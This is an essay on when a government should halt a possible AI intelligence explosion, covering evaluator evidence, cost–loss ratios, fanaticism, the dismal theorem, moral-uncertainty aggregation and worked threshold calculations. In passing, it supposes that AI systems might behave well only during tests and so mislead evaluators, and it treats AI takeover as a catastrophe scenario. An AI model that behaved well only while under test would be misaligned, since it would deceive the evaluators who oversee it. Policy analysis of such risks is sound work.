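Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that an explosion is under way, and then receives a reassuring report from outside evaluators. How far the report should lower those odds depends on how much less often the evaluators would write such a report during a real explosion. If they would write one in 90% of cases without an explosion and in 9% of cases with one, the odds fall tenfold, to 1 to 190, or a probability of about 0.5%.

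That would be enough to call off a halt if the threshold were 1%. With a threshold of one in ten million, the odds would have to fall about 526,000-fold, so the evaluators would have to give false reassurance in fewer than one in 500,000 real explosions, which no evaluator could honestly promise. Suppose they had a 1% chance of missing a real explosion, perhaps because a company withheld crucial data or AI systems behaved well only during tests. A reassuring report could then cut the odds at most a hundredfold. Three such reports could cut them a millionfold if their errors were independent, but the same missing data or deceptive AI could mislead all three teams.

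A delay leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, and if this makes the threshold level off, evidence matters again. If those dangers amount to 0.01% a year, the threshold levels off at 0.13%. A 40-fold cut in the odds is then enough, and one very good report could provide it.

The same problem arises in weather forecasting. Richardson explains that without a forecast, a user does best either to protect every time or never to protect, whichever costs less on average. A forecast has value only if it improves on that policy. In Richardson's example, five-day forecasts of rain or snow for the northern winter of 2001–02 gave no benefit to users whose cost–loss ratio was below 0.2. Protection was so cheap relative to the loss that these users should have protected whatever the forecast was.

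Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the exact condition under which a warning system beats protecting every time. Let M be the chance of no warning before a real event, N the chance of no warning when no event is coming, k the cost–loss ratio and p the probability of the event. The system is worth using only if

**M / N < (k / (1 − k)) × ((1 − p) / p)**

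If p is 5% and k is one in ten million, the right-hand side is again 1 in 526,000. A system that raised false alarms half the time could miss only about one real explosion in a million.

Stephenson assumes that the loss has an upper limit. With that limit, the probability of an event eventually drops below the cost–loss ratio as the event gets rarer, and never protecting becomes the better policy. If the loss has no limit, a large enough loss can justify protection however rare the event is.

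### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

That conclusion is hard to avoid, though many people find it absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

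Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unwelcome features. If it is "reckless", people should give up any certain benefit for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. If it is "timid", people are sometimes permitted to refuse a slightly riskier gamble, however much larger the prize. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

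The paradox also arises for losses, which is the form relevant to a halt. A 99.9% chance of losing ten times as much seems worse than a certain loss. After enough repetitions of this step, a one-in-10²¹ chance of a gigantic loss seems worse than the certain death of everyone now alive. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines "fanaticism" as the view that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Someone who holds this view should accept a halt, however much is lost by halting, if it removes a tiny chance of a large enough loss.

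Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the view despite finding it counterintuitive. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. The research is the better choice by expected value, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Most people feel that the donor should prevent the death, but Wilkinson doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance.

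People who reject fanaticism usually do so in one of two ways. The first is to hold that value has an upper limit. If no catastrophe can be more than 1,000 times as bad as the death of everyone now alive, the threshold in the example can't fall below 1 in 15,000, however many people the future might hold. If the limit is a million times, the threshold can fall to about 1 in 15 million. It is hard to justify any particular limit.

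A limit on the value of the world as a whole would also make distant events strangely relevant, because further happy lives would add less the closer the world already was to the limit. The case for a halt would then depend partly on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad as their number grows.

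Others would ignore very small probabilities, an idea that goes back at least to the 18th-century mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert. This stops remote possibilities from dominating a decision, but any cut-off is arbitrary. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, a danger slightly below that probability would be ignored, while one slightly above it would count in full. Small risks also add up. A society that ignored 1,000 separate dangers because each had a probability of 1 in 20,000 would be ignoring a nearly 5% chance that at least one would occur.

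I find neither escape obviously better than accepting fanaticism.

### When the dispute affects a halt

The dispute matters less for a halt than the size of the loss suggests. If there is a 5% chance of an explosion, the halt has a 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75%, chance of preventing a catastrophe. Based on figures from Shulman and Thornley, an American's risk of dying in a car accident over a decade is about 0.1%, and hardly anyone thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. People who reject fanaticism can therefore support a halt if the chance of an explosion is 5%, even if their reason is the enormous size of the loss.

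At a probability of one in ten million, the same halt would have a 1 in 67 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A government that still ordered it would be relying on the kind of reasoning that critics of fanaticism reject. If the threshold levels off at 0.13%, a halt at the threshold has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is small, but people insure against risks of that size. So the dispute mainly affects what a government should do after the evidence has become very reassuring.

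Tiny probabilities can also enter the calculation through the estimate of how large the future would be. Suppose the loss is enormous only because there is a 0.01% chance that humanity would otherwise fill the galaxy. Even if the chance of an explosion is 5%, the halt then has at most five chances in a million of saving a galactic civilisation. Someone who ignores chances that small should leave out this scenario and use a much smaller value for the future, even though the chance of an explosion is not tiny.

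### The dismal theorem

The discussion so far has assumed that the probabilities are known. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks what happens when people have to estimate the chance of an extreme disaster from limited experience. In the climate case, nobody knows exactly how strongly the planet will respond to greenhouse gases.

Economists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a limited number of studies. Allowing for errors in that estimate produces a curve with "fat tails", on which extreme disasters are improbable but much less so than on a bell curve. As disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than their harm rises, whereas on a bell curve with a known spread it would fall faster and the expected harm would be finite. Weitzman concludes in his "dismal theorem" that there is no limit to what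 people should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption. More data make extreme outcomes less likely, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.

A similar problem can arise with the size of humanity's future. If each possible future is ten times as large as the last but half as likely, it adds five times as much to the expected loss. The total then grows without limit, so the threshold formula would have no finite severity to use.

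To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that consumption has a floor below which civilisation in effect dies. The level of the floor depends on a counterpart, for civilisation as a whole, of the value of a statistical life. If this value is 100 times current consumption per person, the floor is 1% of current consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. The results can depend heavily on this value, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman thinks leaving out the worst outcomes is no better, because the answer would then depend on the analyst's choice of cutoff. He includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of disasters that might be comparable to the worst climate outcomes, though he thinks climate change is the greater worry.

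In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem relies on treating near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. On that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10²⁰. Nordhaus proposes treating such an outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad, as governments do when they put a high but finite value on preventing a death. He also points out that the theorem includes no policy choice. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they give no reason to prefer one policy to another. The threshold formula allows for this by counting only the loss that a halt would avert.

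In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) reviews the objections and finds only the one about infinite harm convincing. The theorem can be extended to policy choices, for example, if no policy is certain to make the future safe. But if the harm has a limit, sufficiently improbable outcomes don't affect which policy is best. The remaining question is how bad the worst outcome is, which Millner regards as partly ethical.

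Anthoff, in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, tested whether the problem arises in practice, using estimates of climate damage from three widely used models. The estimates from two models did not support the theorem, but those from the third did when it discounted future harm only slightly. The test needs many estimates of the loss, and there are far more for climate change than for AI.

If only people now alive count, the severity scale already includes the finite value that Nordhaus asks for, because it counts the death of everyone as 1. Fat tails can't push the average loss far above 1 unless the explosion might lead to fates much worse than death. The theorem is a much bigger problem for longtermists who put no limit on the value of the future.

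### What a democracy can act on

Shulman and Thornley raise a political objection to using longtermist losses. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of mildly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose permanent residents trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would remove any government that tried, so they conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on such losses. The same objection would apply to a rule requiring a halt whenever the chance of an explosion exceeded one in ten million.

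They would rather have governments use ordinary cost–benefit analysis and add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help humanity recover from a catastrophe. This approach gives moderate thresholds for a halt. If voters cared as much about humanity's future as about the survival of everyone now alive, the severity of extinction would double to 2, and the threshold in the example would fall from 6.7% to 3.3%.

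Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this compromise, because the cheapest and most effective safety measures already pass an ordinary cost–benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. They want longtermists to commit to the compromise even in private, partly out of respect for fellow citizens and partly because people who fear extreme demands may refuse to work with longtermists.

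This argument applies poorly to a halt, which is a single large measure that could fail the ordinary test and still remove a lot of risk. If the chance of an explosion is 1%, well below the 6.7% threshold for people now alive, the halt fails the test. Yet it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 percentage points, which is comparable to the 0.1 to 0.5 points that Shulman and Thornley expect from their whole programme. Longtermists who gave up the halt could therefore sacrifice more than the compromise is supposed to require.

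Voters may also be wrong about how much is at stake, and the people with the most to lose from extinction have no vote. Voters' views can change when they think about the long term, as the survey by Schubert and colleagues found. Shulman and Thornley welcome attempts to persuade voters, but they object to governments acting on longtermist losses before the public accepts them. Their objection therefore limits what a democracy can do, but it doesn't settle how large the loss is.

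### Averaging losses or sharing influence

People who are unsure how much the future counts need a way to combine the different valuations. Suppose someone gives 45% credence to counting only people now alive, 45% to also counting one future generation worth twice as much as the present one, and 10% to counting a future worth a million times as much as the present generation. If everyone dies and the future is lost, the severity is 1, 3 or about a million. The corresponding thresholds are 6.7%, 2.2% and 7 in 100 million.

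Averaging the losses gives a threshold of 1 in 1.5 million, the same as in the earlier example with only two views, because the loss on the longtermist view makes up almost all of the average. Setting the loss to zero on the other two views, which together have 90% of the credence, would change the threshold by less than 0.01%. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who combines moral theories by expected utility and gives any credence to a reckless one must be reckless too.

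The same thing can happen when economists add up the preferences of different people. Millner shows that a catastrophe can be infinitely bad in society's valuation even if no individual considers it so, because the people most averse to risk dominate the total. They can do so even if they are a vanishingly small part of the population.

An alternative is to give each view a fixed share of influence, as in a parliament where delegates for each view hold seats in proportion to its credence and decide by majority vote. The threshold for a halt is then 2.2%. Below it, only the longtermist delegates want a halt, and they have 10% of the seats. Above it, the delegates who count one future generation join them, which makes a majority of 55%. The threshold stays at 2.2% even if the longtermists decide that the future is worth a trillion times as much as the present.

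However, majority voting can be unstable. If the delegates who count only people now alive had 51% of the seats instead of 45%, the threshold would jump to 6.7%. A simple vote also ignores how strongly the delegates care. Longtermists might give up their votes on every other question to win this one, and a parliament that allowed such trades could reach a lower threshold.

Another way to set each view's influence is to treat the loss of everyone's life and the future as equally bad on every view, and rescale the harm from the halt to match. That harm is then 0.01 for those who count only people now alive, a third of that for those who add one generation, and almost nothing for longtermists. Dividing the average harm, 0.006, by the 15% chance that the halt prevents a catastrophe gives a threshold of 4%. But this method discards the longtermists' main claim, that far more is at stake than other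 people think.

The table compares the three methods. In the last column, a delay also exposes humanity to other existential dangers of 0.01% a year.

| Method | Future worth a million | Future worth a trillion | Future worth a million, with other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the losses | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1.5 trillion | 0.13% |
| Majority vote | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Equal stakes | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

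A government that put the chance of an explosion at 5% would order the halt whichever method it used. If it then lowered its estimate to 0.5% after reading a new report, it would lift the halt if it used voting or equalised the stakes, but keep it if it averaged the losses.

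## How each choice moves the threshold: worked calculations

The threshold for the same two-year halt can be below one in ten million or above 100%, depending on the inputs used to calculate the loss. The table starts from certain extinction that the halt would completely prevent, then changes the inputs, mostly one at a time. Each threshold is the cost of the halt divided by the avertable loss, a × q × S.

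| Case | a × q × S | Avertable loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction, fully averted | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.01 / 1 = 1% |
| Extinction has a 30% chance | 1 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 / 0.3 = 3.3% |
| The catastrophe is an AI takeover | 1 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.18 = 5.6% |
| The halt removes half of that risk | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.09 = 11% |
| The halt comes late and removes a tenth | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.018 | 0.01 / 0.018 = 56% |
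| Recoverable catastrophe that kills 10% | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 / 0.015 = 67% |
| Recoverable catastrophe that kills 1% | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.01 / 0.0015 = 667%, never halt |
| Extinction, with a future worth a million times the present generation | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000,001 | 150,000 | 0.01 / 150,000 = 7 in 100 million |
| The same, with other dangers of 0.01% a year | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000,001 | 150,000 | 200.01 / 150,000 = 0.13% |

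The cost in the bottom row is 200.01 instead of 0.01 because two more years of exposure to other dangers put 0.02% of that enormous future at risk.

If we count only the years that people alive today can already expect to live, and leave out fates worse than death, the threshold for a halt that sacrifices this much cannot be lower than 1%, because a, q and S are already at their maximum. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 0.5% chance of happening could therefore justify the halt only by also counting future people or the longer lives that a safe explosion might bring.

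Preventing a recoverable catastrophe that kills 1% of people, or 83 million, could never justify this halt. Even if an explosion is certain, the halt has only a 15% chance of preventing the catastrophe, so it saves about 12 million lives on average but does as much harm as 83 million deaths. With the same q and a, the catastrophe would have to kill at least 6.7% of people, or about 550 million, before the halt could be worthwhile. If the halt did a tenth as much harm, the threshold for the 1% catastrophe would be 67%.

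### Which choices matter most

The next table ranks the choices by how far they move the threshold. Unless noted, each row keeps the other inputs at the values used for the 11% threshold (q = 0.3, S = 0.6 and a = 0.5).

| Choice | Range | Threshold | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting future people, if waiting does not endanger them | F from 0 to 1 million | 11% to 7 in 100 million | 1.7 million |
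| A contained disaster or extinction | S from 0.01 to 1 | 667% to 6.7% | 100 |
| Counting future people, with other dangers of 0.01% a year | F from 0 to 1 million | 11% to 0.13% | 80 |
| Counting longer lives after a later, safer launch (extinction only) | 0 to 1,400 years | 6.7% to 0.2% | 30 |
| How dangerous an unhalted explosion is | q from 0.1 to 0.9 | 33% to 3.7% | 9 |
| How much of the risk the halt removes | a from 0.1 to 0.5 | 56% to 11% | 5 |
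| How deadly a takeover is | S from 0.25 to 0.9 | 27% to 7.4% | 4 |

The order depends on the ranges. The range for q runs from the 10% that experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute for a catastrophe after rapid AI progress to Kokotajlo's 90% for a takeover in a race at nearly full speed. Less informed people might disagree far more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, cites a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events.

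The avertable share would also rank much higher if its range included lower values. For example, if safety research needs decades and the halt removes only 2% of the risk, the threshold is 278%.

A choice that changes the threshold by a large factor doesn't always change the decision. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of an explosion should already halt at a threshold of 11%. Counting future people changes the threshold by the largest factor, but it doesn't affect this person's decision unless it raises the threshold. The assumption about how deadly a takeover would be has the smallest factor, but it can change the decision. For the least deadly takeover in the table, the threshold is 27%, so this person should carry on.

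For someone who gives an explosion a 1% chance, the order of importance reverses. Even with q and S both at 0.9, the threshold is 2.5%, so arguments about how explosions end are unlikely to persuade them. Their decision could depend on whether future people or much longer lives count.

### Choices that multiply and choices that interact

Because a, q and S are multiplied together, a given proportional change in one changes the threshold by the same factor whatever the others are. Cutting q from 0.3 to 0.1 triples the threshold, and cutting a from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies it by five. Doing both multiplies it by 15, from 11% to 167%.

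These inputs can be varied separately in the arithmetic, but people's beliefs about them are less independent. Someone who thinks an unhalted explosion has a 90% probability (q) of killing everyone, because the safety problem is extremely hard, may also think that the halt's two years of research would remove only 2% of the risk. The avertable loss is then 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Someone who puts q at 3.6% and thinks the halt would remove half of the risk gets 0.036 × 0.5, which is also 0.018, so both have a threshold of 56%.

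Recoverability works differently because its importance depends on who counts. Suppose q is 0.3, a is 0.5, and a catastrophe kills 90% of people. Assume also that if the survivors never rebuild, the rest of their lives is half as good as it would otherwise have been.

| Who counts | Survivors recover | 1% chance that they never recover | Survivors never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
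| A future worth a million, no other dangers | 7.4% | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 15 million |
| A future worth a million, other dangers of 0.01% a year | Never halt | 13% | 0.13% |

For people now alive, a failed recovery raises the severity only from 0.9 to 0.95, because few of them would be left to suffer from it. For the long-term future, the possibility of a failed recovery can lower the threshold about a millionfold, and most of that drop occurs as the chance that the survivors never recover rises from zero to 1%.

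The bottom row gives a stranger result because it assumes that advanced AI would eventually end the other dangers, so a halt prolongs them. Someone who accepts this and expects a full recovery should never halt, even though the catastrophe would kill 7.5 billion people, because the 0.02% risk to the future outweighs those deaths. This changes once the chance that the survivors never recover exceeds about 1 in 750. A reader who finds the conclusion against halting monstrous has a reason to distrust the valuation, but then can't consistently use it to support thresholds of one in 15 million.

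### From single values to ranges

Nobody knows these inputs precisely, so single values give a false impression of accuracy. Suppose each input has three equally likely values: 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for q, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for a, and 0.25, 0.6 or 0.95 for S. If the inputs are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations, each with its own threshold.

| Summary of the 27 combinations | Threshold |
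|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.3% |
| Calculated from the average avertable loss | 11% |
| Median | 21% |
| Average of the 27 thresholds | 50% |
| Highest | 400% |

The correct threshold is 11%. The average avertable loss is 0.09, the same as with the middle values alone, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages.

The threshold is above 100% in four combinations. In all four, the halt removes only a tenth of the risk, and three also have the lowest value of q.

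If the inputs are not independent, multiplying their averages no longer gives the average avertable loss. Suppose that halts work worst when explosions are most dangerous, so that a is 0.1 when q is 0.5 and 0.9 when q is 0.1. The average avertable loss then falls to 0.058 and the threshold rises to 17%. If halts instead work best when the danger is greatest, the threshold falls to 8%. Researchers who think safety needs decades of work tend towards the first pattern, while the estimates of AI Futures Project members fit the second. This disagreement moves the threshold by only a factor of two.

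### Why the losses have to be averaged first

Averaging the thresholds instead of the losses is a mistake, though it looks just as reasonable, and in the example it gives 50% instead of 11%. To see why, suppose that safety research during the halt is equally likely to go well or badly, and that the halt would avert a loss of 0.19 if the research goes well but only 0.01 if it goes badly.

| | Research goes well | Research goes badly | Average |
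|---|---|---|---|
| Avertable loss | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Threshold | 5% | 100% | 53% |
| Net benefit of halting if p is 20% | 0.028 | −0.008 | 0.010 |

The average loss of 0.10 gives a threshold of 10%, so someone who gives an explosion a 20% chance should halt. The bottom row confirms this, since the halt does more good if research goes well than harm if it goes badly. If they used the average of the two thresholds, 53%, they would carry on.

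Averaging the thresholds gives the wrong answer because a threshold can rise without limit, while the loss from a useless halt is at most 0.01. If research that went badly averted nothing, the threshold in that scenario would be infinite, and so would the average. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a halt would achieve nothing would then rule it out.

Health economists met this problem when they compared treatments by cost per unit of health gained. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) showed that the right figure is the average cost divided by the average effect, and that averaging the ratios can lead to inefficient choices. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 programme that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. Over many such programmes, each life saved costs an average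 of $100. Averaging the three possible costs per life ($10,000, $100 and about $50) instead gives nearly $3,400.

The distortion comes from uncertainty about the benefit. *Economic Evaluation Under Ambiguity and Structural Uncertainties* (Andrews, 2025) proves this for several ways of making decisions. Uncertainty about the cost alone does not distort the average threshold. If the avertable loss is 0.10 and the halt is equally likely to cost 0.005 or 0.015, the thresholds are 5% and 15%, and their average is the correct 10%. Andrews also finds that regulators who look at ratios may approve fewer treatments than they should. Similarly, when the loss is uncertain and the cost of a halt is fixed, the average threshold is always too high, which favors too few halts.

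Some people refuse to assign probabilities to the scenarios. They can use minimax regret, which chooses the action whose worst shortfall from the best available action is smallest. In the example with 27 combinations, the avertable loss lies between 0.0025 and 0.4275. Halting has a regret of almost 0.01 if the loss is at the low end, and carrying on has a regret of p × 0.4275 − 0.01 if it is at the high end. The two regrets are equal when p is 4.7%, which is the threshold. Applying the rule to the thresholds themselves would instead give the midpoint between 2.3% and 400%, which is 201%.

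Another rule, maximin, judges each action by its worst result, so the threshold depends on what counts as a result. Andrews measures how much an action improves on the status quo, so a halt passes only if it does better than the status quo in every scenario, and here it never passes. Under the rule Lashkari describes, a result is the total harm. The worst case is then a very dangerous explosion and a halt that removes only a tenth of the risk, which gives a threshold of 21%. Two equally pessimistic people using maximin could therefore disagree about whether a halt is ever worthwhile.

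### Common errors

The threshold should be compared with the chance that an explosion is real, and the easiest mistake is to compare it with the chance of catastrophe instead. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 25% chance, and gives catastrophe a 20% chance if nobody halts the explosion. Their overall chance of catastrophe is then 5%. With S at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the threshold is 17%, so they should halt, because 25% is well above it. If they compared the threshold with the 5%, they would carry on, but they would be counting the 20% twice, because the formula already includes it as q.

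Using a survey's overall estimate of catastrophe as q is a related mistake. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. On a separate question, the median answer was a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines outperforming humans at every task. If every catastrophe came through such an explosion, q would be 0.05 / 0.2, or 25%, and the threshold would be 13%. Putting the 5% directly into the formula gives a threshold of 67%. The 25% is rough, because catastrophes could also happen without an explosion, which would make q lower. The median researcher also gave the general argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. Dividing by 50% instead of 20% gives a q of 10% and a threshold of 33%.

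Two people with the same overall estimate can also have quite different values of q. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the estimate into a chain of four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are misaligned, and that initially good goals go wrong later because nobody can correct them. If P₁ to P₄ are these probabilities, the total is

**P₁ × P₂ × (P₃ + (1 − P₃) × P₄)**

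Setting the probabilities of all four links to 0.5 gives a total of 19%, and setting them to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives almost the same total, 19.5%. If the arrival of transformative AI stands for a real explosion, q is the combined probability of the links after the first, which is 37.5% in the first case and 19.5% in the second. If the catastrophe is extinction and the halt removes half of the risk, the thresholds are 5% and 10%, respectively. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations, since they know of no expert estimates of the separate links.

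*AI pause can be the best course of action* (2024) argues that a pause can be right at a baseline risk of only 5%, whereas some people hold that ruin must be more likely than not before a pause makes sense. The calculation supports the paper's claim if the pause removes enough of the risk. If the overall chance that everyone dies is 5% and the pause removes half of it, the pause averts an expected loss of 0.025, two and a half times the reference cost. It would break even at an overall risk of 2%. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, an overall risk of 5% would be too low to justify it.

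Treating survey risks that include disempowerment as risks of extinction makes the threshold too low. It is 40% too low if S should be 0.6 instead of 1, and too low by a factor of 20 if most of the risk is a takeover that kills almost no one, with an S of 0.05. Longtermists can make a far larger error by counting the future in the loss but not in the cost, which is the difference between the last two rows of the first table.

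The most common error is probably to assume that a halt removes all of the risk, because "halt" sounds like an end to the danger. If the halt removes only a tenth of the risk, this assumption makes the threshold ten times too low.

Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, which makes a wrong threshold look sensible. Suppose that an explosion has a 20% chance of being real, q is 0.3, S is 0.6 and the halt comes so late that it removes only a tenth of the risk. The correct threshold is 56%, far above 20%, so a halt is not worthwhile. Someone who assumes that everyone would die and that the halt removes the whole risk gets a threshold of 3.3%. If they also use their overall 6% chance of catastrophe as q, they get 17%, which is still below 20%, so they wrongly order the halt.
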